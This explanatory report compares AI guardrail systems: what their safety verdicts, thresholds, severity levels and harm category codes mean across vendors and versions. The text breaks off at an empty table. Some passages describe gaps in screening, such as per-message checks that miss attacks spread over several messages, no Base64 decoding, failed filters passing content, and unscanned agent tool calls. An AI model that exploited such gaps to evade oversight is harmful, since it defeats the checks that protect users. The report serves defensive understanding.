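# How AI guardrail systems differ in what their safety verdicts mean

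## What is a safety verdict, and how can its meaning drift?

Guardrails are components that screen an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions. Companies put them around chatbots, coding tools and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software) to stop problems such as help with weapons, leaks of personal data and attempts to hijack the system. Many guardrails use a guard model, usually a language model, to classify content by whether it breaks a set of rules. The verdict is the result the guardrail reports. It can be a word, a category code or a number, and other software or a person usually acts on it.

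Guardrail makers choose their own verdict words, and those words can report different things. In an invented example, a user asks a company's assistant, "How can I get into my ex-husband's email account?" and three guardrails screen the message. The first returns "unsafe" because the request fits a category in its written rules, unauthorised access to accounts. The second returns "flagged" because a privacy score exceeded a threshold that an engineer chose, but it lets the message through. The third returns "blocked" because the company built the assistant for tax questions and stops everything else. The first verdict is a judgement under a harm policy, the second reports a score above a threshold, and the third records an action. All three can be true of one message, and any of them can be true without the others. Reading the log as three votes for "harmful" would be a mistake, since the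 third guardrail would also have blocked a question about gardening.

### Where guardrails sit

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) divides guardrails by position. Input guardrails check the user's message and, in an agent, also tool results and the contents of the agent's memory. Output guardrails check tool calls (the instructions by which an agent acts on outside systems) and replies to the user. Some toolkits cover several positions. *guardscope* (2026) describes NeMo Guardrails as having checks for input, output and execution. LlamaFirewall combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its rules), a check that the agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. An alarm from LlamaFirewall could therefore mean a jailbreak attempt, an agent that has strayed from its goal, or insecure code.

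Verdicts on a model's input and output can differ without contradicting each other. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a harmless request for a picture that produces an inappropriate one. "Safe" is then correct for the input, and "unsafe" is correct for the output. Many products screen only one of the two, and a "safe" verdict from them gives no information about the one they don't screen.

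### The parts of a verdict

To know what a verdict means, a reader needs six things: the unit judged, the policy, the coverage, the finding, the threshold and the action. The social network Bluesky publishes enough about its moderation to identify all six. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bluesky screens images. A commercial classifier, Hive, returns 128 scores for each image, and Bluesky's rule engine turns some of those scores into labels.

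| Part | What it settles | Bluesky's automated image screening |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | What the guardrail looked at | One image, or one frame of a video |
| Policy | The written rules on what counts as a violation | Bluesky's label definitions and community guidelines |
| Coverage | The harms the guardrail can detect | Only the Hive categories that Bluesky's rules consult |
| Finding | What the guardrail detected | For example, "self-harm" |
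| Threshold | The score at which a finding counts | 0.96 for self-harm, 0.90 for sexual activity |
| Action | What happens because of the finding | The post receives a label |

An image that scores 0.95 for self-harm gets no self-harm label, so a missing label doesn't mean that an image scored low. A label also doesn't necessarily mean that content is banned. Bluesky's guidelines allow consensual adult sexual content as long as it is labeled.

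The unit being judged matters most for agents. The command `rm -rf /` tells a computer to delete everything on it. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), a content classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard judges the text around that command and doesn't consider that the deletion is irreversible. A "safe" verdict would then describe the text, but the person relying on it probably wants to know whether the action is safe. Other guard models judge several units at once. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, separately judges whether the request was harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the reply was harmful.

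Majumdar and colleagues directly measured the effect of policy by running Llama Guard twice over the same 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, once with its own taxonomy (its list of harm categories and their definitions) and once with Bluesky's policy in its place. It labeled 11.5% of the posts "unsafe" under its own taxonomy and 7.5% under Bluesky's policy.

A "safe" verdict can only mean that the guardrail found none of the harms it checks for. Google advertises four policy categories for its guard model ShieldGemma, so a "safe" verdict under those four is no evidence about harms outside them.

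Even specialists can easily conflate findings with actions. When Artificial Analysis used two general-purpose models as classifiers, it asked them whether content "should be blocked" and required the answer "safe" or "unsafe", so the models had to answer a question about an action with a word that describes a finding. The firm also converted every guard model's native format, such as harmful/unharmful or yes/no, into "safe" or "unsafe". A benchmark needs a common format to score the models side by side, but this conversion loses most of the distinctions in the table above.

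Two-valued verdicts cause a further problem when a case is unclear. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that many guards for agents return one of two answers and escalate every case they cannot settle, meaning they pass it to the user to decide. Its own design returns "execute", "ask" or "refuse", which separates a request for more information from a judgement that the action is wrong.

### Two kinds of drift

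Semantic drift is a difference in what the same verdict word means. It occurs between systems, and it occurs within one system over time.

Two of NVIDIA's guard models provide a small example of drift between systems. Both number their harm categories, and the numbers match through S13. One list then has an "Other" category at S14 that the second lacks, so every later code is off by one. S16 means fraud in one system and malware in the other, so software that adds up S16 findings from both will count fraud and malware as the same harm.

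A verdict's meaning can drift over time without any visible change. If Bluesky raised its self-harm threshold from 0.96 to 0.98, the label would keep its name but cover fewer images. A new policy text, a retrained model or a new rule about what happens after a finding could also change what a label means without changing its name. Human labels can drift too. The two researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts by hand discussed their disagreements on the random sample, revised their guidelines and applied the new version to the remaining posts. "Unsafe" therefore meant something slightly different by the end, although they recorded the change.

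Drift is different from classifier error. A guard model makes an error when its verdict departs from its own policy, and a better model would make fewer errors. Drift can occur even with perfect models, because two guards that apply their own rules without mistakes would still disagree wherever those rules differ. A rise in the share of flagged messages does not prove drift, since users may have started sending worse messages.

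In practice, differences of definition are hard to separate from errors, as the Llama Guard experiment shows. When Llama Guard used its own taxonomy, only 9% of the posts it flagged were unsafe under Bluesky's policy. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, the figure rose to 16%. Some of the apparent error was therefore a difference of definition, but about five in six flags were still wrong after the switch. Even some of these may come from a difference of definition. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that training on a fixed taxonomy makes the model hard to redirect, so it may still have been applying some of its old definitions.

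### Errors, and why accuracy misleads

A false alarm is harmless content that a guardrail flags, and a miss is harmful content that it lets through. Three ratios describe them:

- recall = harmful items flagged / all harmful items
- specificity = harmless items passed / all harmless items
- precision = harmful items flagged / all items flagged

Harm is rare in ordinary traffic, so overall accuracy is nearly useless. Human annotators judged 27 of the 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. A guardrail that never flagged anything would have been correct on 97.3% of them. Bluesky's deployed system raised no false alarms on this sample (precision 1.00) but missed almost nine in ten of the unsafe posts (recall 0.12).

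All these ratios require someone to decide the right answers first. When nobody has, people usually compare two guards with each other instead, but rarity also causes problems in that comparison.

### Measuring agreement when harm is rare

Suppose two guards, A and B, screen the same 1,000 messages. Both flag 5 messages, A alone flags another 5, B alone flags another 5, and neither flags the remaining 985. Raw agreement, the share of messages on which the verdicts match, is (5 + 985) / 1,000 = 99%.

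Most of that 99% would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by asking how often two unrelated raters would match if each kept its own flagging rate. Write *a* for raw agreement, and *p*A and *p*B for the share of messages that each guard flags. Then

*e* = *p*A × *p*B + (1 − *p*A) × (1 − *p*B)

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *e* = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, and kappa = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

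Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different correction, AC1. Gwet assumes that chance agreement arises only on the items where at least one rater is guessing, that a guess matches half the time, and that raters who split their answers evenly are probably guessing more. With *p* as the average of the two flagging rates, this gives

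*g* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

AC1 = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

For the two guards, *g* = 0.0198 and AC1 is about 0.99. The same 1,000 messages therefore give an agreement score of 0.49 or 0.99, depending on the formula. The guards flagged 15 different messages between them, and both flagged 5 of those.

The table varies the number of shared flags and keeps everything else fixed.

| Flags in common | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Shared, of all messages flagged |
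|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.99 | 5 of 15 |
| 0 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0 of 20 |

Two guards that never flag the same message can still score 0.98 on AC1 when flags are rare. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) traces this to *g*, the formula's correction for chance agreement. *g* is the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree, so it shrinks towards zero as flags become rare, which is when chance agreement is most likely.

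Gwet was addressing a real problem, though, because kappa can fall when harmful messages are rarer, even if the guards are just as accurate. If two guards are each right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, Gwet's equations give a kappa of 0.81 when half the messages are harmful, but only 0.14 when 1% are. AC1 stays high in the second case, at 0.89. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 case study that Gwet co-wrote, describes the same problem in clinical practice, where pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of one personality disorder, but kappa went as low as 0.565.

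The complaint is much weaker for guardrails. At 1% harm, most of what those two accurate guards flag is false alarms, and only about one in five of either guard's flags is shared by the other. Kappa is low because the guards mostly flag different cases. In Gwet's worked example, two raters sort 125 people and agree on 94% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is just below zero. Gwet treats this as a paradox, but if the rarer answer were "flagged", the raters would have flagged seven cases between them with none in common, which most operators would want to know.

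Raw agreement shows how many verdicts would change if one guard replaced the other, which is 10 in every 1,000 here. When flags are rare and the two guards flag at similar rates, kappa is close to the share of one guard's flags that the other repeats, which was half in the example. Kappa can change sharply when counts are small (a sixth shared flag would have raised it to 0.60), and it should not be compared between samples with very different amounts of harm. AC1 mostly follows raw agreement when harm is rare, so it adds little information about the flags. Majumdar and colleagues, who use AC1 to compare models, attribute its very high values on random posts largely to the prevalence of safe content. The plain overlap, 5 of 15, is the easiest to interpret and the best guide to whether two guards detect the same things, although it doesn't show which one is right.

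The verbal grades that often accompany these statistics were devised for kappa by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) reproduces the scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Applying these grades to AC1 would move the two guards from moderate to almost perfect agreement even though no verdict had changed, and Vach and Gerke argue against using them this way.

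The hand-labelled Bluesky posts show how misleading a high percentage can be in real data. In the random sample, the two annotators initially agreed on 969 of 1,000 posts, but the 31 disagreements outnumbered the 27 posts they finally judged unsafe. If a study publishes all four counts (both flagged, only A, only B, neither) rather than just "97% agreement", readers can calculate every statistic in this section.

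## What do "flagged", "blocked" and "escalated" mean in current products?

In most current products, "flagged" means that the system detected something in the content, and "blocked" means that it stopped the content. OpenAI's moderation service flags content but never stops it, and Microsoft's cloud has one field for what a classifier detected and another for whether the service withheld the content. But a "block" verdict from Google's screening service is an instruction that other software has to carry out, and Microsoft sometimes writes "flagged" where it means "blocked". "Escalated" has the least settled meaning of the three words. It can refer to at least four different procedures, and it isn't a value in any of the verdict fields below.

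### The fields side by side

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that classifies text and images. Microsoft Foundry (part of the Azure cloud), Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor screen traffic to and from AI models. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for companies that run their own checks. Llama Guard and WildGuard are downloadable guard models.

The table follows OpenAI's guide as of November 2026, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* as of October 2026, and Microsoft's guardrail documentation as of May and June 2026. Microsoft's definitions of its severity levels, Amazon's *ApplyGuardrail* reference, and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.telemetry* are undated. The rows for Llama Guard and WildGuard describe the output format of the released models, not a service as of 2026.

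| Product and field | Unit judged | What the value means | Who sets the threshold | Does it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: `flagged` | Text, an image or both; a model's input and output get separate results | At least one category is flagged | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI: `categories` | Same | Yes or no for each of 13 categories | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI: `category_scores` | Same | Confidence, from 0 to 1, that the content falls in the category | Nobody, unless the developer adds one | No |
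| Azure: `severity` | A prompt or reply; for agents, also tool calls and their results | How grave the content is: safe, low, medium or high | Microsoft defines the levels | No |
| Azure: `detected` | Same, depending on the risk | The classifier found, for example, an attack, copied material or personal data | No severity threshold applies | Only if `filtered` is also true |
| Azure: `filtered` | Same | Azure withheld the content | The customer; the default for harm categories is medium severity | Yes |
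| Bedrock: `detected` | A prompt or reply | The content breaches the customer's configuration | The customer | No |
| Bedrock: `action`, per content filter | Same | BLOCKED or NONE | The customer | Yes, if BLOCKED |
| Bedrock: `action`, overall | Everything in one call | Whether the guardrail intervened | The customer | Yes, if it intervened |
| Model Armor: match found or not | One prompt or reply | For harm categories, confidence reached the chosen level | The customer | Only in blocking mode, and only if the calling software acts on it |
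| Llama Guard: `safe` or `unsafe` | A user's message or a model's reply | Whether the text breaks the policy in the prompt | Built into the model, unless the operator adds one | No |
| WildGuard: three yes/no answers | A request and the reply to it | Harmful request? Refusal? Harmful reply? | Built into the model, unless the operator adds one | No |
| NeMo Guardrails: `rail.stop` | A request, at one input or output check | The check judged it unsafe and blocked it | Depends on the check | Yes |

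Customers set the thresholds in Azure, Bedrock and Model Armor, so two companies can get different verdicts on identical text from the same product. In Azure, the calling software can also change the threshold from one request to the next by naming a guardrail that overrides the usual one. A log of Azure verdicts is therefore hard to interpret unless it also records which guardrail applied. Bedrock's response includes the identity and version of the guardrail that produced the verdict.

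### Findings without actions

A developer can send content to OpenAI's moderation endpoint in a separate request, or ask for moderation results alongside a model's reply. In the second case the model still writes its reply, and OpenAI advises developers to check the results before showing that reply. The company describes the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A flagged request can therefore appear in a log next to a full answer. If the application streams the reply as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, when the user may already have read it.

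A flagged output doesn't prove that the model misbehaved, because a refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the user who announced the feature took a flagged output to mean that the model had failed to refuse. WildGuard avoids this confusion by recording refusals separately. When a model declines a harmful request, WildGuard's three answers are "yes" for a harmful request, "yes" for a refusal and "no" for a harmful reply. OpenAI's two flags, one for the input and one for the output, don't record whether the model refused.

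Azure reports what it found and whether it filtered the content in separate fields. In a sample response from Microsoft, `detected` is true and `filtered` is false for a reply that matches source code from a public repository, which means the classifier found the match and Azure let the reply through. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, Azure returns a severity level instead of `detected`. At the default threshold, a prompt with low-severity violence gets the level "low" and a `filtered` value of false.

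Azure customers choose between two actions, "annotate" and "annotate and block". "Annotate" reports the finding but lets the content pass. Microsoft offers this option for models but not for agents, where every control that detects a risk also blocks. The same finding can therefore stop an agent but leave a chatbot's reply untouched.

Bedrock has a similar setting called detect mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which the violence filter returns `detected` as true and `action` as NONE. AWS recommends this mode for testing a guardrail before it affects customers. Model Armor's version, "inspect only", logs violations and lets everything through. Google Cloud notes that this mode is useless unless the customer has turned on logging. In both products, the findings logged during a test period are for content that users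 received.

### Exceptions

Microsoft uses "flagged" inconsistently. One of its troubleshooting entries is headed "Content flagged unexpectedly", but it describes legitimate content being blocked. In the same document, the severity threshold determines what the guardrail "flags", and a separate setting determines whether it also blocks. A support engineer who receives a complaint about "flagged" content would have to check the `filtered` field to find out what happened.

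In Google Cloud's Model Armor, a "block" can be a recommendation. Google Cloud first describes the "inspect and block" mode as preventing offending content from proceeding, but later says that Model Armor "provides a verdict to block the request" and that the calling software must do the blocking. If that software doesn't act on the verdict, the log shows a block but the user still gets the content. Some gateways (software that sits between an application and its models) act on the verdict automatically. TrueFoundry's, for example, blocks whenever Model Armor reports a match.

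When a company uses Bedrock to check text separately from any model, AWS returns a stock message if the guardrail blocks the text, and the application has to show this message in place of the original. Bedrock's overall result has only two values, for "intervened" and "none", although a guardrail can either replace a whole reply or mask a single name in it. A developer has to check the results for individual filters to tell which happened.

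Bedrock's `detected` field also combines a finding with a threshold. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* defines it as whether content "breaches the guardrail configuration", so a customer who changes the configuration can change what counts as detected. The `confidence` field next to it is closer to a pure finding. So are Azure's severity levels, since Azure can report them even at levels the customer has chosen not to block.

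NeMo Guardrails treats a finding and a block as a single event. When a check, which NVIDIA calls a rail, finds a request unsafe, the toolkit returns a refusal message and adds one to its count of blocked requests. NeMo's use of "rejected" is more confusing. Two counters track "rejections", and both count requests that the toolkit turned away because it was too busy. But another field uses "rejector" for the component that rejected a request while the input checks and the model were running in parallel. Someone reading a chart of rejections could therefore mistake heavy traffic for attacks.

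A block can also apply to harmful content that the model has already written. When an output check stops a reply, NeMo can store the original and the refusal as separate log entries. Sometimes the user has already seen part of the reply. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, which describes the Azure service in 2024, a streamed reply reaches the user in segments until the filter detects something it should stop.

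### What "high" means

Bedrock, Model Armor and Azure all have settings called low, medium and high, but these measure different things, and the products differ in whether low or high is stricter.

| Product | What the levels measure | What the "high" setting catches |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Confidence that the content is harmful | Everything from low confidence upwards |
| Model Armor | Confidence that the content is harmful | Only near-certain cases |
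| Azure | How grave the content is | Only the most severe content |

An engineer who copied a "high" setting from Bedrock to Model Armor would go from the strictest option to the loosest. Bedrock's setting is the strength of the filter, so a higher value catches more, while the other two settings, including Model Armor's, are the level content must reach to be caught, so raising them catches less.

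Microsoft's current documentation labels its filter settings backwards. The overview and the page on severity levels both call "low" the "least restrictive" setting, even though it flags the most content, everything of low severity and above. They call "high", which flags only the most severe content, the "most restrictive". Microsoft's 2024 documentation correctly described filtering at all three levels as the strictest configuration. In a separate programming interface for Windows, Microsoft also treats "low" as the more cautious choice. The current labels are probably a documentation mistake, since the described behaviour is the same throughout, but they could mislead customers. Microsoft's best-practice list advises customers to "start restrictive, then relax" by beginning with higher thresholds and adjusting downward, but those steps would have them start with the loosest filter and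 tighten it.

### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a score and a flag for each category, but OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which a flag appears. Two examples suggest that there isn't a single cut-off. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image that the endpoint flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. In OpenAI's *Moderation*, the sample output for a frame from a war film has a score of 0.38 for graphic violence but no flag for it. The thresholds may differ between categories, or OpenAI may have changed them between the two results.

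This limits what a developer can do with the flag. The developer in the forum thread wanted to allow harmless pictures of skulls and weapons, and asked whether to ignore flags with a score below 0.5. Without the threshold, a developer can't tell whether 0.35 was borderline or well above the line. Bluesky publishes the cut-offs for its labels, and Bedrock returns the threshold with the score for one of its checks, which tests whether a reply is supported by its source material.

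The scores can also change, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint. It warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Its sample output names the model "omni-moderation-latest", which doesn't identify a version. A company that stores these results could find that a score of 0.6 meant something different last year and have no record of when it changed. OpenAI also offers the model under a dated name, which would be more informative in a log.

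OpenAI has also changed its definition of `flagged`. In an older version, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, it meant that the model "classifies the content as violating OpenAI's usage policies". It now means that the model classifies the content as "potentially harmful". The field is still either true or false, so a program reading it could not detect the change from its value.

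Flags are also more reliable in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports test results as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The results range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. Categories that are rare in the test data tend to score lower on this measure, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024, on text only.

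### Why OpenAI's scores don't convert to Azure's severity levels

While moving a product to Azure, Jimstacy2 (2024) asked on Microsoft's help forum for a way to convert between the two services' ratings, in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. A Microsoft employee replied that no direct mapping existed but suggested a rough one: up to 0.3 for "safe" or "low", 0.3 to 0.7 for "medium", and anything higher for "high". The employee added that this mapping would need testing.

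The rough mapping fails because OpenAI's score is the model's confidence that content belongs in a category, while Microsoft's severity level rates how bad the content is. A film still of a fistfight and a photograph of a beheading are both clearly violent, so both could score close to 1 for violence. Under Microsoft's definitions, the first would be low severity, as an image with little gore, and the second would be high. If their scores were equal, any formula that converts scores to severity would give both images the same level and get at least one wrong. A message that is either a bomb threat or a joke might get a middling score, although it would be high severity if it were a threat.

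OpenAI's war-film frame received a violence score of 0.86, which the rough mapping converts to "high". For images, Microsoft reserves that level for explicit and detailed violence with a lot of gore, but OpenAI's model did not flag the frame as graphic. The nearest thing OpenAI has to a severity scale is its pairs of categories, such as violence and graphic violence. Each pair offers only one step up in severity, and the score for the more serious category still measures confidence.

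The difference matters most for people in distress. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The message is clearly about self-harm, so its confidence score could well be high. The rough mapping would then convert that score to "high" severity, which Azure blocks by default. A company that used the mapping to copy Azure's behaviour could therefore block a request for help that Azure would let through.

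A company could run both services on the same sample of messages and record how often each range of scores goes with each severity level. This would help it estimate how many messages a switch would affect, but it would not translate individual verdicts. The company would also have to repeat the comparison for each category and after every upgrade.

### When no finding means no check

A low score or an empty field can mean that the product didn't check for that kind of content. Seven of OpenAI's 13 categories work only on text, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. If a developer sends an image alone, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for these categories, which looks the same as a finding that the image contains none of this content. In OpenAI's sample, the unsupported categories have tiny scores above zero, so a program that tests for exactly 0 could miss them. The field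 that lists which types of input each score applies to is a better sign, because it is empty for a category that the model didn't check.

A failed check can also look like a pass. If OpenAI's moderation step fails during a request for a reply, the result contains an error where the scores should be. On Azure in 2024, a request went through unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow, and Microsoft returned the normal success code with an error message inside the filter results. Software that checked only whether the request succeeded would have treated the reply as screened. In NeMo Guardrails, the field that records a block stays empty when a request passes, and it is also missing when the operator has switched tracing off.

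Other gaps come from configuration. In an example from Microsoft, a company sets violence detection on a model and then assigns the agent built on it a separate guardrail, which covers only the user's input and the final output. The agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, so nothing scans the agent's tool calls for violence. Model Armor examines each prompt and reply separately, without the earlier conversation, so an attack spread over several messages could produce a series of "no match" results, each correct for its own message. It also doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64.

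Bedrock's response includes the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total number in the text. These figures show how much of the text the guardrail screened, but not which harms it screened for.

### Four meanings of "escalated"

The word "escalated" alone doesn't identify who receives a case or whether anything waits for the decision.

| Where the case goes | Does the content or action wait? | Who decides |
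|---|---|---|
| A stronger classifier | It can, for as long as the classifier takes | Software |
| A person who approves actions | Yes, until the person answers | Usually the user or an operator |
| A review team | Not necessarily | Staff of the application's owner or of the AI provider |
| An outside body | The report doesn't depend on a pause | A hotline, and then possibly the police |

In the first arrangement, a fast classifier screens all traffic and sends doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate one. "Escalated" then means only that the first classifier couldn't decide, and many of the cases may turn out to be harmless. It would be a mistake to count them as harmful, or to count the two classifiers' results as separate incidents.

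A hold for approval is most common with agents. The "ask" verdict in *SAFETY SENTRY*, for example, pauses an action until the user decides. This kind of escalation takes effect immediately and leaves the decision to someone who may have less information about the risk than the software, but who knows what the task was meant to achieve.

Flagged content may go to reviewers at different companies. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results to send content to their own human reviewers, who would apply the developer's rules. Microsoft runs a separate process to detect abuse of Azure by looking for patterns in a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. When this process flags content, authorised Microsoft employees may examine it and confirm or correct the classification. The two reviews could reach opposite conclusions about the same prompt,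 because the developer's staff would judge whether it suits their application, while Microsoft's staff would judge whether the customer is misusing Azure.

Google's Content Safety API, a tool for finding child sexual abuse material, gives each image or video a review priority. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that a higher priority means the material is more likely to be abusive. The priority therefore measures confidence, although it could be misread as a ranking of how urgently a child needs help.

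Child safety is also where companies most clearly separate internal review from outside reporting. The API vendor BudgetPixel uses "escalated" for sending suspected abuse material to a human reviewer, and "reported" for what follows if the reviewer confirms the suspicion. OpenAI reports all the child sexual abuse material it identifies, including uploads and requests, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house, and bans the accounts involved.

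According to OpenAI's account of its reporting in the first half of 2025, NCMEC reviews the reports it receives and sends them to law enforcement agencies, which investigate. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, and its totals include supplements to earlier reports, so they can't be used to count offenders or separate images.

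## Do harm categories keep the same meaning across systems and versions?

Harm categories often change meaning between systems, and between versions of one system, even when their codes or names stay the same. The plainest mismatches are in the codes. For Llama Guard 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists S7 as privacy and S4 as child exploitation. For one of NVIDIA's guard models, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists S7 as sexual content involving minors and S4 as guns and illegal weapons.

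### Colliding codes

| Code | Llama Guard 3 | NVIDIA's guard model |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Violence |
| S4 | Child exploitation | Guns and illegal weapons |
| S6 | Specialized advice | Suicide and self-harm |
| S7 | Privacy | Sexual (minor) |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Privacy |
| S11 | Self-harm | Threat |

NVIDIA's and Llama Guard 3's lists of harm categories both use the codes S1 to S14, but only S1 names roughly the same harm in both. Suppose a company built its rules around NVIDIA's list, sending every S7 finding to its child-safety team, and then added Llama Guard 3. The child-safety team would start to receive reports of leaked phone numbers, while Llama Guard 3's findings of child exploitation would be labeled S4 and go to whoever handles weapons.

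The output formats make this accident less likely. Llama Guard 3 returns "unsafe" and bare codes such as "S1,S2", but NVIDIA's model returns names, such as "guns and illegal weapons". The codes would collide only if software converted those names back into codes, for example to store both models' findings in one database column. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* shows that the company also hosts Meta's newest guard, which uses the same codes as Llama Guard 3. A developer could therefore easily end up using both numbering schemes.

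A code's meaning also depends on the prompt. When operators replace Llama Guard's list of categories, as the Bluesky researchers did, the codes refer to the new list. Inan, Upasani and colleagues trained the first version to work this way (*Llama Guard*, 2023). They shuffled the category numbers between training examples so that the model wouldn't memorise them. In some examples, they also deleted every category the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A log entry of "S7", or even "safe", is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

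### Same name, different boundary

Names are more informative than codes, but two categories with the same name can cover different content. Meta has published two sets of definitions for Llama Guard 3, one for operators to put in the prompt and another in the model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*.

| Category | Definition for the prompt | Definition in the model card | A case that fits only one |
|---|---|---|---|
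| Privacy | Sensitive personal information about private individuals | Nonpublic information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security | A politician's bank password (card) |
| Hate | Hateful content about protected characteristics, or content that perpetuates negative stereotypes | Content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics | A mild joke that relies on a stereotype (prompt, arguably) |
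| Sexual content | Nude adults, erotic descriptions or explicit depictions of sex acts | Erotica | An explicit but clinical account of sex (prompt) |
| Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice | The same, plus claims that dangerous activities or objects are safe | A claim that a frozen lake is safe to walk on (card) |

Operators can give Llama Guard 3 only the category names, or they can add full descriptions. If they give only the names, the category boundaries come from the model's training. Two companies could therefore run the same version with different definitions of privacy, and both would log violations as S7.

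Inan and colleagues point out that two perfectly aligned taxonomies could still differ in how much they allow. They also found that some categories had no counterpart in other tools. For example, Perspective API, an older tool for scoring toxic comments, had no category for self-harm. To calculate overall scores for such tools, they counted a harmful text as caught if any of the tool's categories flagged it, so a tool that flagged bomb-making instructions as sexual content would have been scored as correct. A good score therefore shows that a tool can separate harmful from harmless text, but not that its categories match those of other tools.

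### Harms that one list splits and another merges

Guard systems and their versions categorize kidnapping differently. Llama Guard 1 gave it as an example of criminal planning, while later versions count it as a violent crime. A test taxonomy in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lists kidnapping separately from physical violence. If a guard model is asked whether a text about a kidnapping contains physical violence, the correct answer in that test is "no".

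Shieldstral is a guard model that answers yes-or-no questions about content, so that operators can write their own policies. Its developers generated training examples using a taxonomy drawn from 11 existing ones. They wrote a separate taxonomy from scratch to test whether the model could apply unfamiliar categories.

| Area | Training taxonomy (73 categories) | Test taxonomy (52 categories) |
|---|---|---|
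| Hate | 15 categories | 4 categories |
| Sexual content | 3, grouped by explicitness | 4, split by consent |
| Privacy | 2 | 4, including trade secrets and identity theft |
| Crime | 13, in one group | 12, in three groups |
| Health | 4, including a need for suicide support | 4, including child abuse |
| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | 3 | None |

Ten of the test taxonomy's 12 broad groups have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy, but none of the narrow categories match one to one. A table that maps one taxonomy's labels onto the other's could therefore match "privacy" or "hate" approximately, but not the narrow categories that determine how a case is handled. For example, the training category "need suicide support" identifies a person in distress, while the nearest test category, "suicide promotion", identifies content that encourages suicide, so a combined count would mix people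 who need help with material that endangers them.

One team wrote both taxonomies in this comparison and made them differ on purpose, so that the model couldn't pass the test by memorising its training categories. The comparison therefore can't show how badly taxonomies from different companies match. The team also set a strict standard for a match, treating "indiscriminate weapons" and "WMDs" as different categories even though Meta defines the first in terms of weapons of mass destruction.

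Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, instead merged nine existing datasets into one, called GuardZoo. They first combined overlapping categories, such as one dataset's "violence and physical harm" and another's "violence, aiding and abetting", which left 19 categories. They then merged categories that often occurred together, including hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

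Hate speech and discrimination can occur together, but they are different harms. A landlord who politely turns away applicants of one religion is discriminating, but may never say anything hateful. Shieldstral's test taxonomy puts the two in separate categories that don't overlap. GuardZoo's label combines them, so it can't be translated into Shieldstral's categories without rereading each text.

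Mo and colleagues found that mapping the old labels onto the new list introduced mismatches, so they relabelled all 32,460 items. They used three language models from different companies to classify each item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, to identify which of the 15 categories it violated. The models' labels matched completely on 20,133 items, and human annotators settled the other 12,327, or 38%.

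All three models worked from the new list, so that 38% doesn't measure how much the nine original taxonomies differed. It includes items that every model considered unsafe but assigned to different categories. About 35% of GuardZoo's unsafe items belong to more than one category, which makes an exact match harder. Still, the models often disagreed despite using the same categories.

Existing guard models also performed poorly on the merged list. Llama Guard 3 separated GuardZoo's safe items from its unsafe ones with 70% accuracy, but its average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for naming categories was 4 out of 100. The F1 score rose to 69 after Mo and colleagues trained the model on GuardZoo.

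### How Llama Guard's categories changed

Meta has released four main versions of Llama Guard, and the codes for most harms have changed at least once.

| Harm | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2024) | Versions 3 (July 2024) and 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
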